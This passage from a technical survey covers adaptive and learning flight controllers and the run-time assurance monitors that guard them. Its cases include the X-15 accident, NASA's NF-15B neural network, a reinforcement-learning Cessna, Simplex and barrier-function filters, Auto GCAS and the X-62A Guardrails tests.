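The gain changer therefore acted as a monitor, and it produced both false alarms and missed detections. Pilot commands could set it off, which lowered the gain at bad moments. At other times the gain stayed above the critical value, and the aircraft's motions diverged because of mechanical play and electrical saturation. Over 65 flights, though, NASA found that the aircraft responded almost uniformly across nearly all aerodynamic flight conditions, with the greatest improvement during re-entry. The adaptive gain made the aircraft easier to fly by compensating for failed electronic components, but this was partly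 why pilots generally did not notice the failures.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when the X-15-3 broke up. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to an experiment on the wingtip. Nobody had required environmental tests of this equipment, because it was not considered critical to the flight. A minute after launch, the experiment's motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Adams, reported malfunction lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept saying the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted in yaw near the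 top of its climb and entered a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when switching to manual control, as the procedure required. Although the adaptive controller did not start the emergency, it made recovery impossible, and nothing on board disconnected it automatically.

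### NASA's F-15

Almost forty years later, NASA tested a neural network in the Intelligent Flight Control System of an NF-15B, a modified F-15 with canards (small wings ahead of the main wing). Bosworth writes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the purpose was to make survival more likely after extreme changes in how an aircraft behaves. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, who included the project's pilots, describe the network as software that stores the aircraft's measured responses and uses them to alter control gains. It began learning during flight in 2006. NASA limited the range of flight conditions for the tests.

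The second-generation controller followed the scheme in Tiwari's equations. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* that the controller's reference models reflected pilots' preferences. The controller initially calculated control deflections using aerodynamic values for one fixed flight condition, so the neural network had to compensate for the difference at other conditions. The yaw axis kept a conventional controller without a reference model.

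Slides by Bosworth give the update law and its safeguards. In the notation used here, with $\theta$ for a weight and $\phi$ for the function it multiplies, the law is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -G\left(U_{err}\,\phi + L\,|U_{err}|\,\theta\right)$$

where $U_{err}$ is an error signal, $G$ is the learning rate and $L$ is a damping constant. The first term is the ordinary update law. The second pulls the weight back towards zero. If the error keeps the same sign, the two terms balance when the weight reaches $\phi/L$ in size, so with $\phi = 1$ and $L = 0.5$ it never grows beyond 2, however large the error is. The F-15 also had explicit limits on the weights, and dead zones that ignored small errors and so prevented noise from causing drift.

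Another safeguard is a measure of confidence in what the system has learned. For the F-15, Tech Briefs reports, engineers built one for estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamic properties, to select those good enough for a learning network to use. It judged each estimate mainly by its statistical variance and by how strongly the aircraft had responded. The same idea applies to a network's output. If $P$ is the covariance of the weights, then the variance of the output is

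$$\operatorname{Var}(u_{ad}) = \phi^{\mathsf T} P\, \phi$$

Suppose one weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the aircraft has often made the corresponding movement, and another has a standard deviation of 1. With $\phi = (1, 0.1)$ the output has a standard deviation of 0.14, but with $\phi = (1, 1)$ it is 1.0. The output is seven times as uncertain in the second manoeuvre, with the same weights, and a monitor could reduce the network's influence there. However, the variance shows only how closely the data agree on a set of weights. If a sensor always reads 20 per cent low, its data are consistent, so the variance is low even though the readings are wrong.

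The team simulated two kinds of failure in flight. In the first, the computer changed how strongly the canards responded to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The stability margins improved with the network on. In the second, the computer froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that this halves the available pitching moment and makes pitch commands also roll the aircraft.

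Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that, with the stabilator frozen, adaptation generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep reinforcing each other. The equations above leave out the pilot, who is also an adaptive controller with a delay. NASA later redesigned the network to make these oscillations less likely, and further flights showed a marked improvement.

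### What the stability proofs assume

The standard way to prove that a learning law is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is positive everywhere except at the desired state and never increases. Take a simplified controller with one weight and no accumulated error, and suppose that a constant weight $\theta^*$ would cancel the damage exactly. Then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k e + (\theta - \theta^*)\phi, \qquad V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(\theta-\theta^*)^2}{2\gamma}$$

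Differentiating $V$ and substituting the update law makes the terms containing $\theta$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -k e^2 \le 0$$

Therefore, neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit. This result assumes that the damage is constant, that the network can represent it exactly, that the sensors are accurate, and that the control surfaces respond without delay and never reach their limits. Adding a disturbance $d$, such as a gust, changes the result to $dV/dt = -ke^2 + ed$. This can be positive whenever $|e| < |d|/k$, so small errors can again cause drift. A dead zone should cover this range of errors.

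More sophisticated proofs relax some of these assumptions and add others. For example, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that the motion stays bounded if the commands vary slowly enough, but a pilot trying to recover a damaged aircraft may change them too quickly. Nguyen adds that standard Lyapunov theory shows whether a system is stable but not how close it is to instability, which engineers normally quote as a safety margin.

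Dydek and colleagues used this kind of theory to design a modern controller for the X-15. When a control surface reaches its limit, the controller subtracts the part of the error caused by that limit and adapts only to the rest. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. A reconstructed MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the manoeuvre. The simulation falls far short of supporting their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with today's controllers, because it tested one assumed failure and did not reproduce the misleading instruments or the actions of the pilot and ground control that Barshi and colleagues consider central to the accident.

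Tiwari's method, bounded verification, automates the search for a proof. The engineer chooses the general form of the Lyapunov function, here $V = e^2 + bz^2$, and a program called QEPCAD looks for numbers that make the proof work for every possible state. If $w = u_{ad} - f$ is the network's remaining mistake, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2K_p e^2 + 2(b - K_i)\,z e + 2 e w$$

The published result is that if $w^2$ never exceeds 1, $e^2$ always returns to 1 or below, regardless of the damage and the initial weights.

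This method has the advantage that anyone can check the numbers it finds, and here a check reveals a mistake. The paper gives $b = 10$, but its roll gain is $K_i = 3.5^2 = 12.25$. The middle term therefore does not cancel, and a large enough $z$ can make $V$ increase, so the published certificate fails. Setting $b = 12.25$ repairs the proof, and the theorem holds for the printed gains.

The proof does not use the update law, so it shows that the conventional controller can tolerate small network errors, but not that learning keeps those errors small. Tiwari also analysed the complete system, including learning, and proved it stable if both the damage and the functions $\phi_i$ stay constant. Tiwari calls constant $\phi_i$ a strong assumption, since these functions depend on the aircraft's motion.

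### An unchecked exponential

A proof about equations can also miss mistakes in the code. Thompson and colleagues searched a 2001 research model of the F-15 controller for failures. They planted no errors and did not have the original requirements. They varied 11 settings, eight in the conventional controller and three learning rates, with five ranges for each. Testing every combination would have taken about 49 million simulations, so they chose 487 that together covered every combination of ranges for any three settings.

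Slightly over half of the runs failed by producing "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as infinity divided by infinity. One roll gain was strongly associated with the failures, but no range of that gain was safe. The failures disappeared when the team repeated the tests without the neural networks.

A model checker ran out of memory on the full controller, so the team divided it into parts. They recorded the inputs to the roll network just before a failure and ran the model checker on that network alone. It traced the fault to an exponential function. The program never checked the size of the function's input, and $e^{710}$ is already too large to store in double precision. Limiting the input removed the failures.

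This was research code, and nobody knows whether the mistake was in the design or the programming. The mistake still matters to anyone writing a monitor, because under the usual rules of computer arithmetic any comparison with NaN is false. A monitor that disconnects the network if its output is greater than 5 would therefore leave it connected when the output is NaN, while one that connects the network only if the output is between −5 and 5 would disconnect it.

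### Proving the law or capping its output

Engineers can limit the risk by proving the learning law stable or by capping the network's output. A cap limits the harm from many more causes, including drift, bad sensors and programming errors, and a reviewer can understand it without studying the network. It also helps bound $w$, as Tiwari's first proof requires. If the network's output cannot exceed $M$ and the effect of damage cannot exceed $F$, then $|w| \le M + F$ whatever the network has learned. The proof applies only if $M + F$ is at most 1, which limits it to mild damage.

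Severe damage exposes the cost. Suppose an aircraft's conventional controller damps a disturbance $x$ at a rate of 2 per second, damage destabilises the aircraft at a rate $\delta$, and the network can add damping $\theta$ up to a cap of 3:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (\delta - 2 - \theta)\,x$$

| Damage $\delta$ | Network off | Network capped at 3 | Damping needed from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recovers | Recovers | None |
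| 4 | Disturbance doubles every 0.35 s | Recovers | More than 2 |
| 6 | Disturbance doubles every 0.17 s | Disturbance doubles every 0.69 s | More than 4 |

In the last row, an uncapped network could have saved the aircraft if it learned quickly enough. A monitor that disconnected the network when it reached the cap would do more harm than the cap alone, because the disturbance would then double four times as fast. Nguyen describes the same trade-off more generally, saying that bounds on the adaptive parameters make a controller more robust but worse at following commands, and that a large enough change in the aircraft can still make it unstable.

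Disconnecting the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation that destroyed the X-15, but the damaged Aberdeen jet needed its fast adaptive layer to stay in the air. A rule based only on how much the controller has adapted could not handle both cases correctly. A better monitor would also look for rapid oscillation, as on the X-15, and compare independent sensors before treating the aircraft as damaged. It could then freeze the network's weights instead of disconnecting the network or letting it keep adapting. Freezing stops further drift and keeps any help the network is giving, but it also keeps any errors the network has learned.

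### A Cessna that learned from nothing

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports flight tests of a controller that starts with no model of its aircraft. The tests took place on a Cessna Citation II business jet in November 2022 and in August and December 2023. Konatala and colleagues describe them as the first demonstration of a controller that learns by reinforcement during flight on an aircraft certified to the European standard for large aeroplanes.

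Every millisecond, the controller estimates how the aircraft responds, and 20 times a second it updates its strategy for following pitch-rate or roll-rate commands with little error and effort. It starts with no prior knowledge, so each run begins with deliberate control movements that provide data. One version freezes the learned parameters before its performance is assessed, while the other keeps learning throughout.

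Before the flights, the team used a search program to find the simulated aircraft that the controller handled worst, then retuned the controller for it. The search varied aerodynamic coefficients by up to 10 per cent and control deflections by up to 3 per cent. These ranges are reasonable for an intact aircraft but much smaller than the changes caused by losing most of a wing.

| Campaign | Trials | Marked unsuccessful |
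|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 |

In two of the early failures, the controller had learned parameters with the wrong sign, and in one of these its commands were also inverted. In both December failures, the crew extended the flaps in stages to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. The controller had worked, with slight oscillation, when the flaps were already at 40 degrees before it started. It also worked when the crew made smaller changes during a run, such as extending the flaps to 15 degrees or lowering the landing gear.

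The team moved the flaps to simulate damage, and the controller failed both times it faced the largest change made while it was learning. The team did not test four of the 15 design requirements: turbulence rejection, response quality, tolerance of an engine failure, and handling qualities. The first model-learning phase took 20 seconds, during which the controller was not yet flying the aircraft. By comparison, the Aberdeen jet's fast adaptive layer regained control in about one second.

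## Taking over from an unverified controller

Capping a learning controller's output or freezing its weights can keep an aircraft stable but does not stop it from flying into a hill. Run-time assurance guards against this by checking each command against the vehicle's safety limits before it takes effect. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits the original concept to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, which proposed it for advanced flight controls. Run-time assurance closely resembles Simplex, an architecture from Carnegie Mellon University. Both aim to predict a safety violation early enough to switch to a simpler controller.

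### Pass, replace or modify

Many times a second, the primary controller proposes a command $u_{des}$. The monitor takes the latest estimate of the vehicle's state and predicts the state $x'$ that the command would produce by the next check. In Simplex, the monitor then either passes the command or replaces it with the fallback controller's command $u_b$:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } x' \in C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

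Here $C_S$ is the safe set under the fallback controller. If the vehicle is in $C_S$ at one check, it will be in $C_S$ at the next, because the primary controller's command passes only if it is predicted to lead there, and the fallback never takes the vehicle out of the set. The same reasoning applies at every later check. This holds however the primary controller works, provided that the vehicle starts in $C_S$ and the predictions are correct.

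A vehicle is approaching a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². The primary controller repeatedly commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², and the monitor checks the command ten times a second. If the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall, accelerating until the next check would leave it 48.0 metres away at 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 41.2 metres, so the monitor allows the command. If the vehicle is 43 metres away at 20 m/s, the same command would leave only 41.0 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the monitor applies the brakes instead.

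Engineers can repeat this arrangement at several levels of the same aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone in which one monitor protects stability, another checks the guidance commands, a third checks that the waypoints are safe, and a fourth checks how the mission planner assigns tasks. If a waypoint is dangerous, the drone then changes route long before the ground-collision monitor would have to act.

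### Why takeover begins at 50 metres

The monitor in that example needs only a tenth of a second between a bad command and full braking. A real system has to read its sensors, run its calculations, confirm the problem and build up brake pressure, and the primary controller is still driving during all of this. Suppose the whole delay is $\tau$ and the primary can accelerate the vehicle at up to $p$. The vehicle covers $v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}p\tau^2$ before the brakes bite, and by then it is moving at $v + p\tau$. Takeover must therefore begin while

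$$d \ge v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}p\tau^2 + \frac{(v + p\tau)^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the vehicle travels 6.1 metres and reaches 20.9 m/s. It then needs another 43.7 metres to stop, for a total of 49.8 metres.

| Delay | What the primary does meanwhile | Takeover distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 m |
| 0.3 s | Holds its speed | 46 m |
| 0.3 s | Accelerates at 3 m/s² | 50 m |
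| 1 s | Accelerates at 3 m/s² | 74 m |

The 3 m/s² has to be the most the motor can deliver, rather than the most the controller has been seen to request, because the arrangement is meant to work without any assumptions about the controller. The delay also has to be the worst case, so a monitor that usually responds in 0.3 seconds but occasionally takes one second needs the 74-metre boundary. Clark and colleagues make timing one of their four main research questions, since monitoring software adds load to the computers and may have to work alongside triplicated flight controls.

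### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex lets the vehicle drive at full speed and then brakes as hard as it can, which passengers would find unpleasant and which wears out the actuators. A safety filter steps in earlier and more gently. It needs a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, such as the wall example's $h = d - v^2/2a$, and it allows only commands that satisfy

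$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary $h$ is large, so the vehicle may use up its margin quickly. As $h$ shrinks, so does the permitted rate of loss, and at $h = 0$ the margin may not fall at all. A margin that obeys this inequality never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it cannot become negative. A function $h$ for which some available command always satisfies the inequality is called a control barrier function.

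Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the primary controller's proposal:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

with $u$ also limited to what the actuators can do. For most vehicle models, $dh/dt$ depends on the command in a straight-line way, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

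In the wall example, let $u$ be the acceleration towards the wall, with braking negative. Then $dh/dt = -v(1 + u/a)$, and the inequality becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The filter passes the proposal or the ceiling, whichever is lower. The next table shows the highest acceleration allowed at 20 m/s, ignoring delay.

| Distance | $h$ | Ceiling with $\alpha = 1$ per second | Ceiling with $\alpha = 4$ per second |
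|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 3 m/s² (motor limit) | 3 m/s² (motor limit) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 3 m/s² (motor limit) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² (motor limit) |
| 45 m | 5 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With $\alpha = 1$ the vehicle starts slowing early and smoothly, whereas with $\alpha = 4$ the filter intervenes later and brakes almost as abruptly as Simplex. The acceleration ceiling never drops below −5 m/s² inside the safe set, so the brakes can always provide the required deceleration.

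The choice of $h$ matters more than the choice of $\alpha$. If a designer used the distance alone, $h = d$, then $dh/dt$ would be $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The designer has to include the stopping distance in $h$. For a complicated vehicle, that means finding a safe set, which is the hard part of the method.

The filter may also have no solution when it must satisfy several limits at once. For example, the vehicle may have to stop before the wall without braking hard, because a lorry is close behind. It can satisfy either limit alone, but near the wall no acceleration satisfies both. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how such a filter could help a neural-network controller meet US military airworthiness rules. Their argument requires developers to show that all the barrier functions can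 be satisfied together, and it covers only the hazards that someone has written as constraints. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for when the filter finds no solution.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that anyone can use over the internet, relies on a filter of this kind. Users submit programs, and the laboratory runs them on a group of small robots in an arena about 4 metres across. Its staff could not realistically check every program, so the filter treats each one as a black box and alters its commands only to prevent collisions. The mathematics is manageable because the filter uses a very simple model of each robot, in which commands set the velocity directly and the robot has no stopping distance.

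### Working out the boundary in advance or in flight

For the wall, engineers can derive a formula for the boundary of the safe set on paper. An aircraft has many more state variables, and formulas that engineers can prove safe tend to exclude many states from which it could recover. The computer can instead simulate, at each check, what would happen if the fallback took over now, without computing a boundary. It then tests whether the simulated vehicle respects every limit and ends somewhere it can remain.

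A simulation lasts only a few seconds, so it has to end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A car can stop and a drone can hover, but an aeroplane has to end in something like a circle at a safe height. In a spacecraft example from Hobbs and colleagues, a chaser must stay at least 0.5 kilometres from its target. Some elliptical paths around the target need no thrust, so a chaser that reaches a large enough ellipse can switch off its engine and, in the model, stay safe.

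Simulation adapts to change more easily than a boundary computed in advance. If a drone picks up a heavy parcel, its software can update one number in the model, whereas recomputing the boundary might take hours. But errors grow with the length of the simulated path. A heading error of 1 degree puts the vehicle about 17 metres off its predicted track after a kilometre. The computer also checks only a series of points along the path. At 20 m/s, points half a second apart are up to 10 metres from each other, so the check can miss a lamp post between them unless the designer adds a margin.

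The software that generates fallback plans need not be verified if the computer keeps the last plan that passed a verified check. Suppose an unverified route planner proposes a new escape route every second, and a verified checker tests each one. If the planner crashes or proposes something dangerous, the vehicle can still follow the last approved route to its end. Only the checker, the stored plan and the software that follows it must be trusted, although the stored plan may be unsafe if the checker's model is wrong.

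### Handing control back

After a takeover, the monitor needs a rule for returning control. The simplest rule is to return it as soon as the danger condition clears, but this can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. For example, suppose a drone's primary controller flies towards a fence at 2 m/s, and its fallback takes over within 10 metres of the fence and backs away at the same speed. If the fallback takes over at 9.9 metres, the drone is at 10.1 metres a tenth of a second later, and the primary regains control. With ten checks a second, the command could reverse at every check. Rapid alternation wears out motors and can interrupt other equipment on board. Even if each controller is stable on its own, switching between them at the wrong moments can make a disturbance grow.

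A gap between the two thresholds slows this alternation. If the drone's fallback keeps control until 15 metres, each controller flies the drone for 2.5 seconds at a time. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the fallback stays in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. In some designs, the simpler controller keeps control for the rest of the mission. This prevents alternation, but a single false alarm then lowers performance until the mission ends.

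Returning control to the primary controller is more complicated if the primary is adaptive. While the fallback is in charge, the primary's commands have no effect on the vehicle. If the primary keeps adapting, it may adjust as if the controls had failed and strengthen its commands, making the drone lurch when the primary regains control. Freezing the primary's parameters during the takeover avoids this.

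### Auto GCAS and the unconscious pilot

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, has been in service since 2014 and is a form of run-time assurance in which the primary controller is a human pilot. Its only fallback manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5 g. The computer repeatedly simulates this manoeuvre from the jet's current state and compares the path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. It takes over when the simulated recovery would touch the buffered terrain, without predicting whether the pilot is about to pull up, and returns control as soon as the jet is clear.

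A simplified calculation shows how the takeover height depends on the dive. If the jet keeps a constant speed $v$ and pulls $n$ g from a dive angle $\gamma$, the height it loses while pulling out is

$$\Delta H = \frac{v^2}{g} \ln \frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}$$

At 250 m/s (about 490 knots), with one second allowed for the roll:

| Dive angle | Lost while rolling | Lost while pulling 5 g | Total |
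|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 125 m | 210 m | 335 m |
| 45° | 177 m | 450 m | 627 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 750 m | 967 m |

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country passed out while turning at nearly 9 g on a training flight over Arizona, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* and Hobbs and colleagues. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate of more than 900 feet a second, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

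The student and the instructor later met the team that had tested the system. Air Force Reserve Command notes that they met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot from the same squadron who died in 2001 when a jet without the system flew into the ground. The squadron's commander said the system could have saved both people on board.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier article from the laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, put the figures at 10 and 11. These rescues happened in ordinary service, so they are better evidence than any simulation, but the tally leaves out false alarms and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also states that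 Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, the cause of three quarters of all F-16 fatalities. The 98 per cent figure is an estimate of what the system could do, and the saves alone don't establish it.

The F-35 received the system in 2019, and in 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to start fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

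### Designing around the false alarm

Auto GCAS's developers tried to keep pilots from switching it off in several ways besides delaying takeover to the last 1.5 seconds. They let the pilot interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. They also provided a normal setting and one for deliberate low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The quality of the terrain map became a separate requirement, because a map error could trigger a recovery over flat ground.

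The fixed manoeuvre is also a compromise. An 8 g pull from the 45-degree dive in the table would lose about 260 metres of height instead of 450, so the computer could take over roughly a second later. But a single manoeuvre is easier to verify than a newly optimised path, and pilots already learn to level the wings and pull up. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity markedly improved pilots' opinion of the system.

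A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres. More escape routes allow a later takeover, because the monitor can wait until only one still works before taking control from the pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft. With separate systems, one might avoid an oncoming jet by diving towards a hillside. A combined system can rule out that dive beforehand, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration adds a great deal of cost and time. It is cheaper to keep the monitors separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, which may mean crossing a geofence to avoid the ground.

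### The X-62A's safety trips and barrier filter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental controllers on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Machine-learning programs began to fly it in late 2022, and in September 2023 one of them fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, made this possible. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because the situation looks worse before it improves. The school rated all the AI flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

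A trip also ends the manoeuvre, which is a nuisance when the flight is meant to work close to a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026) flight-tested a gentler system, Guardrails, on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe it was the first control-barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails simulates a fallback, here a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin $h$ that the aircraft would have during the turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

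$$u = (1 - \lambda)\, u_{pilot} + \lambda\, u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the mixing begins. With plenty of margin, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the boundary, $\lambda = 1$ and the fallback has full control. The team chose mixing over the usual optimisation because the optimisation requires calculating how the simulated margin responds to small changes in each of the model's eight state variables, which takes too much computing. With mixing, however, the change to the pilot's command is not the smallest possible.

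If the pilot banks left towards a geofence and the fallback banks right, the mixed commands may average out and hold the aircraft straight for a moment. But flying straight at the fence reduces $h$, which increases $\lambda$, so the fallback's share keeps growing until the aircraft turns away.

A human pilot flew every test, with instructions to try to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Measured result |
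|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed inside, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside the restricted area |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Dived towards both at once | Banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
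| Geofence, altitude and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly, once for ten minutes | Altitude and geofence held, with slight g overshoots |

The aircraft exceeded only the g limits, which were also the only limits for which Guardrails did not use a barrier function. Instead, it capped the command at 4 g, on the assumption that the aircraft would approach the commanded value without overshooting. The real aircraft did overshoot, but a lower cap would have solved the problem.

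The bouncing near the altitude limits is a milder version of rapid alternation. As the pilot pushed towards the floor, the margin shrank, and the fallback gained influence and lifted the nose, which returned influence to the pilot. A steeper mixing function would have damped this motion, but Singletary and colleagues accepted the bouncing so that the pilot would keep some control near the limit.

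Some tests also produced a rapid loss of speed. Guardrails was not meant to prevent this hazard, and its model did not include changes in airspeed. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

All 14 tests, over five flights, counted as successes. If the tests are treated as independent trials, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A hostile human is a fair stand-in for a faulty controller, perhaps harsher than most, but cannot reverse a command 50 times a second, as a faulty program might. The tests also took place at least 18,700 feet up, far above the terrain, with a pilot who could disconnect the system and did so to end one run.

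### When the monitor has the wrong position

A monitor calculates its margin from estimates, and errors in those estimates shift the boundary. If the wall vehicle's distance sensor reads 5 metres too far, a takeover at an indicated 50 metres actually begins at 45, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 7 m/s. To prevent this, the designer has to assume the worst position and speed consistent with the sensor readings. With errors of up to 5 metres and 1 m/s, the takeover distance grows from 50 metres to 59.

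That works only while the errors stay within their assumed bounds. A broken sensor can make the fallback itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention the case in which the F-16's navigation unit wrongly reports which way is up. Auto GCAS might then roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests its data sources and does not activate if one it depends on has failed. The pilot loses the protection but can still fly the aircraft. On a drone with no pilot, switching off the monitor would leave the unverified controller in sole control, so designers need independent sensors or a different fallback that works without the missing data.

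Deliberate interference is worse than random error because an attacker need not stay within any error bound. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile-phone networks, proves that the safety guarantee depends on the monitor having enough trustworthy inputs and can fail outright, rather than weaken gradually, when too many are corrupted.

### When there is no fallback to switch to

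Every method above relies on a controller or command known to keep the vehicle safe, but sometimes none exists. In the earlier example of a damaged aircraft, disturbances doubled every 0.35 seconds without the neural network's help, so the conventional controller could not recover from even a small one. Its safe set was practically empty, and no switching threshold would make it a useful fallback.

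Even a proven fallback doesn't work in every state. Auto GCAS does not pull up at very low speed or excessive angle of attack because doing so could make the jet uncontrollable, so in those states the pilot has no protection against hitting the ground.

When a collision is certain, the monitor may still be able to reduce the damage. Hobbs and colleagues cite a method for free-flying spacecraft that picks the trajectory expected to cause the least damage. A vehicle that can no longer stop before a wall should still brake, or steer for a hedge. A monitor that only classifies outcomes as safe or unsafe has no basis for choosing the less harmful crash, because it rates all crashes the same.

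Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements alone, because the extra monitor and switch cost money, can themselves fail and give attackers another target. So the method suits tasks that are too hard for a simple controller to do well but that it can always abandon safely. Following a lead aircraft in formation is one example, because the wingman can break away. The method does not suit flying with most of a wing missing. Even if the Aberdeen jet had stored an approved escape route every second until the wing came off, those routes would all have been planned for an aircraft with both wings.

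## Continuing in a degraded state after a fault

No controller could restore the damaged Aberdeen jet's wing, so the aircraft had to fly with what was left. Many less severe faults also leave a vehicle in the air or in space with a broken part that will not recover. Once the monitor has detected such a fault, the vehicle has to use its remaining parts differently or attempt something easier.

In *Automated Contingency Management for Propulsion Systems*, Saxena, Orchard and colleagues describe a system for a simulated rocket thruster that responds to faults by accepting some loss to avoid a larger one. It first tries to alter the mission or reconfigure the controls, and enters a fail-safe mode only if neither is feasible.

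| Response | What it gives up | Loss it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with other surfaces or the engines | Agility and precision | Loss of control |
| Replace a dead sensor with a calculated value | Accuracy and computing time | Acting on false data |
| Switch off less important equipment | Whatever that equipment did | Running out of power |
| Relax the goal, for example by skipping a waypoint | Part of the mission | Overloading a weakened part |
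| Take another route | Time and fuel | Terrain or airspace the vehicle can no longer handle |
| Land early | The rest of the mission | A crash if the fault gets worse |
| Enter a spacecraft safe mode | All mission work until engineers intervene | A flat battery or lost contact |

### Steering with the parts that still work

A flight controller can first decide how the aircraft should rotate and then work out which surfaces should produce that rotation. If a surface fails, the second step has to change. Take an aircraft like NASA's F-15, whose two stabilators control pitch and also affect roll. Let $\delta_L$ and $\delta_R$ be the stabilator angles and $\delta_a$ the aileron angle. With illustrative numbers,

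$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{pitch} \\ \text{roll} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta_L \\ \delta_R \\ \delta_a \end{pmatrix}$$

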